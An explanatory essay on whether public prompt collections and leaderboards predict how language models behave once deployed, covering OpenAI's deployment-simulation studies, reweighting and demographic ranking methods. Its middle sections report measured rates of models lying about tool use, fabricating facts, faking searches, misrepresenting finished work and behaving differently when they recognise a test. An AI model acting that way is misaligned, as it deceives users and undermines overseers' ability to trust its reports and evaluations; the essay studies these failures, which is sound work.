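Wang and colleagues left out benchmarks with subjective grading, so nobody knows what the same audit would find in arena prompts. Part of the audit could still be useful there, because an agent can check whether a prompt refers to a missing attachment or contradicts itself even without a correct answer on file. But it can't check a visitor's vote the way it checks an answer key.

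### Where an audit can go wrong

The categories determine which differences an audit can find. Most messages to an electricity supplier might fall under one or two of Hicke and Tomlinson's 30 subjects. The supplier needs narrower categories wherever the best model for one kind of question might not be the best for another. Clustering the prompts within a broad category is a quick way to check whether it mixes such questions.

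Labelling errors can also create false differences between collections. Suppose that 1% of prompts in both collections are about emergencies, and that the model recognises 90% of them. Suppose it also wrongly labels as emergencies 2% of the other prompts in the public collection and 5% of those in the supplier's messages, which mention power cuts more often. The audit would then report that emergencies make up 2.9% of the public collection and 5.9% of the supplier's messages, about twice the share, although the true shares are identical. More prompts would only make the false difference look more certain. An overall kappa may not reveal the problem, because errors in a rare category have little effect on it. The supplier should have people check a sample of the prompts labelled as emergencies in both collections, and a sample of the rest.

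Labelling errors can also make a difference look smaller. If a model correctly labels 90% of coding prompts but also labels 10% of other prompts as coding, true shares of 60% and 20% would appear as 58% and 26%, shrinking the gap from 40 percentage points to 32.

The greatest obstacle for most outsiders is that they lack target data. The Copilot comparison was possible because the researchers had access to Microsoft's logs. Someone choosing a model for a new product has no logs yet, and a member of the public reading a leaderboard has none either. They can compare a public collection with the statistics that AI companies publish, but each company uses its own categories and rarely shows how topic, language and difficulty combine.

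A company with its own logs can do a better audit by comparing them with the collection, and it doesn't need to publish them. Hicke and Tomlinson have released their code and their labels for WildChat, and their paper includes the full instructions they gave the model. The electricity supplier could apply the same instructions to its customers' messages on its own computers and compare the resulting shares with WildChat's. If it used a different model, it would also need to relabel a sample of WildChat with that model, so that the same model had labelled both collections.

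## Do public prompts predict behaviour in deployment?

An audit can show how a public collection of prompts differs from a product's traffic, but not how much the difference would change a result. Measuring that requires testing a model on the public prompts, releasing it, and checking whether the test predicted its behaviour. OpenAI has done this for misbehaviour such as producing hateful text or falsely claiming to have run a search. Its researchers compared forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations, deliberately difficult prompts and WildChat with the released models' behaviour.

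### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, replays stored conversations with a new model to predict how often that model will misbehave once released. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and delete everything that came after each one.
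2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grading model check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real conversations in the same way, and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for a train timetable, got an answer, and then asked how long the journey would take. The simulation keeps the first question, the old model's answer and the second question, but replaces the old model's second answer with one written by the new model. If the grader finds a false claim about using a tool in 200 of 100,000 such replies, the forecast is the same rate.

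The method covers only one reply per conversation. In real use, the new model would also have written the earlier replies, and the user might have reacted differently to them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

### The ChatGPT conversations

The results, which OpenAI published in June 2026, draw on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply.

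GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of behaviour. Williams and colleagues list eleven of these as harmful or disallowed content, including harassment, extremism and unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. All 20 are rare. With GPT-5.4, the most common was presenting information as true after reasoning that it was not, at 322 per 100,000 replies. Extremist content occurred in fewer than five per 100,000.

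The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The "representative" sample therefore covers ordinary text chat on consumer plans, but none of the business software traffic that differs most from public prompts.

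### Difficult prompts and representative prompts

OpenAI's usual safety reports include a test called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real ChatGPT users' prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The simulation also uses real users' prompts, but OpenAI selected them differently, so comparing the two shows how selecting for difficulty affects a forecast.

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the difficult prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content across three model upgrades, which gives 27 changes to predict. In 13 cases the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%).

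The difficult prompts predicted one of these changes incorrectly because they overrepresented unusual cases. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of unsafe replies to difficult prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. In real traffic, the rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000, and the simulation had forecast a fall from 26.1 to 14.3. A new model can do worse on the prompts that earlier models failed while doing better on all the others, which are far more numerous.

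The gap between 92% and 54% still overstates the evidence. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model produced an unsafe reply on the test, so the test predicted no change. Counting these ties as misses is fair, because a test that always gives zero can't predict a rise. But the simulation's own extremism forecasts were only about one unsafe reply per 100,000, so one or two replies may have decided their direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times out of 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Across all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

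The difference between test prompts and deployment is much clearer in the size of failure rates. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 5.7% of the difficult prompts about hate, but hateful content appeared in only 0.039% of its replies in real traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these difficult prompts do not represent average traffic.

To get a usable forecast from the difficult prompts, Williams and colleagues had to convert one rate into the other. For each kind of content, they took the three earlier models' failure rates on the test, $x$, and in real traffic, $q$, and fitted the line

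$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta$$

The formula then converts GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast. This works badly when the new result is unlike the old ones. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the difficult prompts about non-violent crime, so the formula forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

The simulation was more accurate than the converted test for six of the nine kinds of content. A result this favourable would occur by chance about 5% of the time, according to the study's statistical test. Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirming their hypothesis, because they corrected an error in the difficult-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

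### The guess that nothing changes

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this forecast, but the data did not support it ($p = 0.66$).

They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If the forecast rate is $p$, and the grader finds the behaviour in $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

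$$-\frac{1}{N}\left(K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\right)$$

and lower is better. The simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
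| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Three behaviours largely determined the result. Lies about tools became three times as common, which the simulation predicted almost exactly. But its forecast for fabricated facts was far too low, and it lost slightly more there than it had gained on lies about tools. Most of its overall deficit came from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The simulation's forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low.

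Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely changed between the two models, which favours the simpler guess that they would stay the same. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know before a release which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation for those and the old rates for the rest. The argument for running the simulation anyway is that developers can't detect a new problem from the old rates, such as the rise in lies about tools.

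Across the study's 60 forecasts for three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation can be high even without a simulation, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

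The team also made some of its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release. It registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Old prompts and unrealistic replays

A forecast can fail because users' prompts have changed or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. The prompts in that replay came from GPT-5.4's actual users, so any gap between the replayed and actual rates comes from the replay itself. They then compared this replay with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from GPT-5.2's users. Because both replays used the same model and software, any difference between their results is due to the prompts.

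The replay conditions caused the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, which they have since fixed. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that replays of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.2. But its changes to the simulation also prevented a fair check of the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts, so few forecasts have yet been tested against a later release.

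OpenAI now reduces the effect of replay errors by comparing two simulations. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would differ from GPT-5.5, it replayed the same kind of conversations with both models and compared the simulated rates. An error that affects both replays equally cancels out. Evaluators who use public prompts can do the same by testing an old model alongside the new one.

The small error from old prompts is encouraging, but those prompts were only a few months old and came from users of the same product, so the result doesn't show that prompts from other people would do as well. Newer prompts may be better even within one product because, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more between weeks for a single model than between successive models. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions.

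### WildChat in place of private traffic

WildChat provides a harder test because its prompts are older and come from another site. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with each model's actual failure rates on ChatGPT. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. If the true rate were 20 per 100,000, a forecast off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 8 or 49, and one off by a factor of 1.75 would be about 11 or 35.

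| Prompts | Direction of change | Size of failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | Right for 12 of 13 large changes | Wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average |
| Difficult prompts | Right for 7 of 13 large changes | Less accurate than recent traffic for 6 of 9 kinds of content |
| WildChat | Right in 63.9% of comparisons between models | Wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average |

WildChat's 63.9% comes from a different set of comparisons, so the table doesn't show that WildChat predicts direction better than difficult prompts do. WildChat did better than chance, but someone using it to decide which of two models misbehaves less would be wrong more than a third of the time.

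Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two members of the team, tested WildChat more fully in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They replayed about 100,000 of its conversations with five OpenAI models (o3 and the four GPT-5 models), graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and compared the failure rates with estimates from at least roughly 200,000 real conversations per model. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If the predicted rate is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could easily be 1 or 100 per 100,000. Because the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000, the predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a very rare failure from a common one, but not to detect a rise of 50%.

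As with the 0.91, some of this correlation arises only because common failures stay common. Comparing models on one kind of failure at a time gives better evidence. For each kind, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often the failure occurred on WildChat and on ChatGPT. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 across 18 kinds of failure, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. WildChat prompts also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although people wrote them before that model existed.

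### Why the two sets of figures differ

According to the paper, WildChat's average error was about 1.4 times that of recent traffic (2.44 divided by 1.75). Sheahan and Carroll put the ratio at 1.86. They say some of their figures differ because they included more models. They also added biological risk to the list of failures and left out sexual content involving minors. They compared WildChat with replays of each model's own traffic, whereas the paper's comparison used traffic from the previous model.

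The paper's factor of 2.44 and the blog post's factor of 11 also measure different things. The first is an average and the second is a limit that only one prediction in twenty exceeds, so they can both be right for the same predictions.

### Failures in agentic work

WildChat was a much worse predictor of failures that occur mostly when a model works through a task with tools. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 kinds of failure in this group, including lying about tools, calculator hacking and misrepresenting finished work. The raw errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others.

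The figure of 37 times probably reflects a few very large misses. Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of 3.6 times for all eight forms of dishonesty they tracked, including these six. Both figures can be right only if they average the errors in different ways. For example, if WildChat produced almost no cases of a failure that is common on ChatGPT, the ratio between the two rates would be huge and would greatly raise a plain average. The typical agentic forecast may therefore be much better than the higher figure suggests, but a user of WildChat can't tell in advance which forecasts will miss badly.

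Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal that a false statement was deliberate. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. This makes sense, since a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

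### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. For 11 of the models, they could compare the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The rank correlation was 0.973, and the rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

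This is surprising, because the prompts have so little in common. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll give two explanations but don't know which is right. One is that ordinary chats reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to serious situations. The more cautious one is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. In that case, the agreement is only weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

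The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Newer models tend to do better under both methods, so the two rankings would partly agree even if the methods measured different faults. Comparing models released in the same month would be a stronger test.

The judge may also bias the results, since it is an OpenAI model and may favour replies from other OpenAI models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking of the 15 models. But o3 is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

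### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. If so, even a test with the right mix of subjects would underestimate the failure rate. Williams and colleagues checked whether replayed chats look like tests by having GPT-5.2 classify complete conversations as real use or evaluations. It classified 5.4% of real chats and 5.1% of replayed chats as evaluations. For conventional evaluations, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests of dishonesty, the share was 98.9% to 100%.

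The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or instructions to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". These results show that a model can recognise such tests when asked, but not that it thought about being tested while answering. However, the reasoning GPT-5.2 produced while answering also differed between tests and chats. It mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real chats and 0.007% of replayed ones.

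This advantage may not extend fully to arena prompts. Many of the real chats that the detector misclassified as evaluations came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Arena visitors also like to ask test questions, so the detector would probably flag more of their prompts. Williams and colleagues did not run the detector on WildChat or arena prompts.

Replays are also less convincing when a model uses tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the commands' results. In an early version, a judge shown one real and one replayed session mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of past commands and read-only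 access to online services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

The next generation of models showed more awareness of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. The judge picked the replay as real 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in an evaluation in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so some of the gap between replays and originals may reflect differences between models, and OpenAI therefore considers the 42.6% more informative. Still, the close match between real and replayed chats with GPT-5.2 isn't evidence that newer models will be equally unaware during long tasks. An outside evaluator would have even more trouble making such replays realistic, because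 a public prompt rarely comes with the files and tools that the user had.

### How an atypical collection can still predict

WildChat's success seems to conflict with the evidence about who uses it. Hicke and Tomlinson found far more fiction and programming in WildChat than on Bing Copilot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes WildChat as probably the best public dataset available, but not a representative sample of ChatGPT users.

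Both findings can be true because, under the mix formula, a wrong mix causes an error only if the score varies between types of prompt. Suppose 32% of WildChat's conversations would have to change subject to match ChatGPT's mix of subjects, the same share as for Copilot's light users. If a failure's rate ranges from 10 to 40 per 100,000 depending on the subject, the forecast is wrong by at most about 10 per 100,000. If the true rate is 25 per 100,000, the forecast is off by a factor of at most about 1.6.

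The same reasoning explains the poor results for agentic failures. A failure might occur in 300 of every 100,000 replies in which the model uses a certain tool, and in no other replies. If the model uses that tool in 10% of ChatGPT replies but only 0.1% of WildChat replays, the true rate is 30 per 100,000 replies and the forecast is 0.3. The forecast is 100 times too low because WildChat prompts so rarely lead the model to use the tool.

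This explanation fits the results, but OpenAI has not published failure rates by subject, which would test it directly. WildChat could also have done well because errors in different subjects happened to cancel out.

The two lines of research also use different standards of accuracy. In OpenAI's study, a forecast of 12 failures per 100,000 counts as good when the true rate is 20. An arena score needs to be far more precise, since the winner changes if a model gets 49% of the votes instead of 51%. WildChat can therefore be good enough for estimating roughly how often a model misbehaves but still be a poor basis for choosing between two good models.

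### How far OpenAI's results carry

OpenAI studied its own models, using its own graders and traffic that nobody else can inspect. The company published several results that were unfavourable to its method, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. But no other developer has released a similar comparison, so the results may not hold for models trained in other ways.

WildChat might also predict the behaviour of other companies' models less accurately than that of OpenAI's, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. The conversations OpenAI replayed came from people using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so OpenAI models wrote any earlier replies in them. The Petri comparison can't settle this, because it didn't check any model against real traffic.

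The "actual" failure rates are also imperfect, because they come from the same kind of grader that labelled the simulated replies. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both sets of replies, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while both are half the true rate. The study therefore tests whether the prompts and the replay are realistic, but not whether the grader is accurate.

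The method cannot detect very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. Evaluators still need difficult and adversarial prompts to look for rarer failures.

None of these studies tested preference rankings, so their accurate forecasts of hate speech or false claims about tools don't show that arena votes predict which model a company's customers will like. To test that, the company would need to have its customers compare models on their own requests, then check whether the public ranking had predicted the winner.

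### API scores and chatbot scores

OpenAI's largest errors came from the way it ran the model, and outside evaluators face a similar problem. They usually send prompts through an API, while most people use a chatbot's website or app, which adds hidden instructions and software around the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested whether this changes the results. Between March and May 2026, they put questions from nine standard benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. They asked each question five times and sent the paired requests within seconds of each other.

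All seven systems scored lower on the websites than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average, but the gap varied a great deal. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower on the website. On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API (92.4% to 87.3%) but slightly lower on the website (88.3% to 89.0%).

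The ranking of the seven systems carried over only partly, with an average rank correlation of 0.52. It carried over worst where the systems had similar scores. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, and 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. Like an unrepresentative mix of prompts, how evaluators access a model matters most when they are choosing between systems with similar scores.

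Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the websites. For five of the systems, they added publicly circulating versions of the hidden instructions. The average size of the gap, in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how randomly the models choose their words had no clear effect on accuracy, and changing how long they reason made a clear difference in only one of eight tests. An outside evaluator therefore can't count on removing the gap by adjusting the available settings.

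The study can't show what causes the gap, because companies don't reveal which version of a model runs on their websites. Some of the gap could come from differences between the models themselves. The researchers also turned off memory, personalisation and, where they could, web search, and they asked standard test questions, so the gap could be larger or smaller in ordinary conversations.

Anyone evaluating how well ChatGPT's website serves its users should therefore be careful with API results, even if those users wrote the prompts. API results are more relevant to a company that builds its own help desk on an API, because its customers will use the model through that API. The company should still test with its own instructions, documents and tools in place, since these can also change the model's answers.

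## Correcting an unrepresentative test

Once a company has measured how its own prompts differ from a public collection, it can try to correct the public score. It can give some prompts more weight than others, or use a rating method that predicts results for prompts the company supplies. The organisations that run rankings can also recruit different voters or combine the votes differently.

### Reweighting by type of prompt

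The simplest correction gives each prompt a weight equal to its type's share of the target use divided by its share of the test:

$$w_k = \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

In the earlier invented example, coding made up 60% of prompts on the public site and 20% in the company. Each coding prompt therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.6, or 1/3, and every other prompt gets 0.8/0.4, or 2. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the 600 coding prompts count as 200 and the 400 others count as 800. Model A wins 60% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the rest, so its weighted score is (120 + 320)/1,000, or 44%, which matches its score on the company's mix of prompts. Its unweighted score was 52%. For arena votes, the evaluator multiplies each vote's term in the Bradley-Terry fit by the weight of its prompt.

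The corrected score is less precise, because four fifths of it now depends on only 400 prompts. The statistician Leslie Kish worked out roughly how much precision unequal weights cost:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1{,}000^2}{600\times\frac19 + 400\times 4} \approx 600$$

The 1,000 weighted prompts carry about as much information as 600 prompts collected in the right proportions, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 4.0 percentage points. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistical software R, gives an equivalent rule: multiply the variance by one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, a factor of 1.67 here.

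The loss depends on the company's mix of prompts as well as the collection's. A company with 50% coding prompts would keep the equivalent of 960 of the 1,000. If coding made up 95% of the public prompts, the company with 20% coding prompts would keep only about 78. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, warn survey designers not to carry this kind of factor from one survey to another, and the same advice applies here.

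An evaluator can often avoid the loss by choosing prompts before anyone judges the answers. From a pool of a million public prompts, they can draw 200 coding prompts and 800 others. Weights are mainly useful for votes that people have already cast.

Reweighting doesn't always change the winner. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU with its 57 subjects weighted equally, by number of questions, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The scores changed but the ranking did not, and the leader stayed about 10 points ahead of the runner-up. However, even the double weighting was mild, raising the 23 subjects' combined share from 40% to about 58%. To match Bing Copilot's mix of subjects, about 32% of WildChat's conversations would have to change subject. The 10-point lead was also much wider than the gaps at the top of most leaderboards.

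Readers can try out different mixes of prompts without calculating weights. Jung and colleagues built an interactive leaderboard where people choose the kinds of prompt that matter to them and see how the ranking changes.

### What weights cannot repair

Suppose 10% of the company's requests concern its own expense software, which nobody on the public site has mentioned. The formula would divide 10% by zero, and no other weight would help, because the test contains no evidence about how either model handles such requests.

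The company can still work out how much the gap matters. If A would win 44% of the remaining requests, its overall score lies between 39.6% (if it loses every expense question) and 49.6% (if it wins them all). B is the better choice either way. If expense questions made up 15% of requests, the range would be 37.4% to 52.4%. Because that range includes 50%, the company would need to test some expense questions.

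Reweighting by topic also fails when prompts on the same topic differ between the public data and the company. Suppose A wins 64% of comparisons on short coding puzzles and 24% on coding tasks that involve long files. If nine in ten public coding prompts are puzzles, A wins 60% of public coding comparisons, as before. But if nine in ten of the company's coding prompts involve long files, A wins only 28% of coding comparisons there. Its true score across all the company's prompts is 37.6%, but reweighting by topic still gives 44%.

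Reweighting can even make a score less accurate. Suppose the company's coding prompts do resemble the public's, but A would win 55% of the company's other prompts instead of 40%. A's true score is then 56%. The original 52% was closer to that than the corrected 44%, and it correctly showed A ahead.

*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimates scores in deployment with a method that has two requirements. Every kind of prompt in the target use must have some chance of appearing in the test, and prompts of the same kind must produce the same pattern of results in the test and in the target use. The evaluator can check the first requirement by counting the prompts of each kind, but checking the second takes results from the target use, which the evaluator doesn't have.

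Narrower types make the second requirement more likely to hold, but they also leave fewer public prompts in each type, so the weights become more uneven and more types have no prompts at all. If a hospital matched public prompts by medical specialty, difficulty, language and length, a handful of prompts might receive most of the total weight.

### Predicting ratings for individual prompts

Narrow types of prompt are hard to evaluate in arenas too. Requests about SQL, a language for querying databases, make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have to collect up to about a million votes in total.

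Their method avoids sorting prompts into types at all. It starts with an ordinary language model and replaces the final layer, which normally chooses the next word, with one that produces a Bradley-Terry coefficient for every model on the leaderboard. They trained it on up to 1.5 million arena votes covering 130 models. For each vote, the system reads the prompt and adjusts its coefficients to make the actual outcome more probable. It can then read a new prompt $z$ and predict a whole leaderboard for it, before any model has answered:

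$$P(m \text{ beats } m' \mid z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\theta_{m'}(z)-\theta_m(z)}}$$

To get a ranking for a company, the evaluator feeds in a sample of the company's prompts, averages the predicted win rate for each pair of models, and fits one set of ordinary Bradley-Terry coefficients to those averages. The averages reflect the company's mix of prompts, so the evaluator doesn't have to define prompt types or calculate weights.

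Frick and colleagues tested the predictions in several ways, including on 41,507 votes they had kept out of training. On those votes, the best version predicted outcomes better than the ordinary leaderboard did. Its advantage over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's advantage over guessing that every outcome was equally likely.

They also used the predictions to build a router, a system that sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. They entered four versions in the arena in January 2025 and collected 8,616 votes. All four scored higher than the best single model available to them, and the top one led by 25 points, enough to win about 54 of every 100 votes against it. That version also scored higher than a larger one, which Frick and colleagues attribute to chance. The general result is harder to dismiss, because a router can beat its best component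 only if different models are better on different prompts and the router correctly predicts which.

For Chinese and mathematics prompts, averaging predictions over 100 to 250 prompts produced rankings about as close as possible to those based on actual votes. But 250 prompts may not be enough for every company. The system had already learned from a very large number of arena votes, including votes on Chinese and mathematics prompts, so the test shows that it works on kinds of prompts that arena visitors often write.

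The only test outside the arena used LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with checkable answers. The largest router scored 59.3, higher than any single model it could choose from. This is encouraging, but exam-style questions are no more like the requests a company's help desk receives than arena prompts are.

The predictions also reflect the tastes of arena visitors, so the method corrects for what people write but not for who judges the answers. If a law firm supplies its own prompts, the system still predicts which answer an arena visitor would prefer, rather than which one a lawyer would.

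Predictions for unusual prompts are probably less reliable as well. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used a simpler statistical model to estimate how the ranks of five older language models changed with prompt length. The ranges of plausible ranks were narrow for short prompts and widened as prompts got longer, until the order of several models was no longer clear from the data. A company whose users paste in long documents can expect the same problem. Frick and colleagues describe their method as a partial solution for a business that wants to know whether switching to a cheaper model would hurt its customers.

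### HUMAINE

Another way to correct a test is to choose the participants. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, did this for a ranking called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports results from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom who compared 28 models.

Prolific recruited people from 22 demographic groups in the US and UK: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several groups. Each group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, enough to study groups that are small in the population.

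Participants earned £9 an hour and chose their own topics, but were asked to pick something relevant to their work, studies, hobbies or daily life. Each message went to two unnamed models at once, and participants had to send at least three messages before choosing a winner. They also compared the models on reasoning, communication, conversational flow and trustworthiness. Another model checked for careless messages, and Prolific removed participants who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

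If a 60-year-old Republican prefers a certain model, it isn't obvious whether age or politics explains it. Petrova and colleagues separated such influences with a hierarchical model, which estimates effects for many groups together. Each language model $i$ has a general skill $\theta_i$, plus an adjustment for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics, which add up to $u_i$. Its advantage over model $j$ for that voter is

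$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt3}(u_i - u_j)$$

The larger $\eta$ is, the more likely $i$ is to win. The factor $1/\sqrt3$ keeps the three adjustments combined on the same scale as a single adjustment. If the data show no consistent pattern by, say, ethnicity, the method shrinks all the ethnicity adjustments towards zero, so it doesn't treat chance differences in one group as real preferences.

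Petrova and colleagues calculated an overall ranking by weighting each group's adjustment by its share of the population. If people aged 55 and over made up a quarter of the sample but 40% of adults, their adjustment would count for 40%. The researchers describe these weights as census data, but neither country's census collects data on political affiliation, so the shares for political groups must come from another source.

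Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

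Some of these shifts must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. But the groups were of similar size, so chance probably doesn't explain why age had about twice the effect of ethnicity. Prolific says in *HUMAINE*, its account of an earlier round with 27 models, that the differences between groups were not large enough to fundamentally alter the leading positions.

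The study's results don't show whether older people have different tastes or ask about different things, because its statistical model includes the voter's demographic groups but not the topic of the conversation. If older participants asked more health questions and Gemini answered those well, the results would show a preference for Gemini among older people even if everyone had the same taste.

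HUMAINE also doesn't correct for what people write about. An LLM judge classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, information seeking made up 24% of messages. The categories differ, but the gap is so large that the study setting probably explains much of it. People who have to start a conversation for a study may find it easier to ask a question than to bring a report that needs editing.

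### Showdown

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how Scale AI, whose contributors' prompts provided the evidence on professions, collects votes for its Showdown ranking in a more natural setting. The company's free chat application occasionally asks contributors to compare the next reply from their current model with one from a rival model. Contributors can decline before seeing either reply. If they accept, the conversation continues from the reply they prefer.

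| | HUMAINE | Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Paid participants in the US and UK | Scale's contributors, from over 100 countries |
| Occasion | A conversation held for the study | A pause in a conversation already under way |
| Age | Separate recruitment of three age bands | Median of 31, with 7.4% aged 55 or over |
| Technical prompts | 2.4% technical assistance | 12.4% coding |
| Main adjustments | Demographic weights | Reply length, formatting and loading time |

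Showdown's prompts come from people who were already using a chatbot for their own purposes, so they are probably more natural than HUMAINE's. No small group dominates the votes, since each person can have only one account and people with fewer than 20 comparisons cast 95.3% of the votes.

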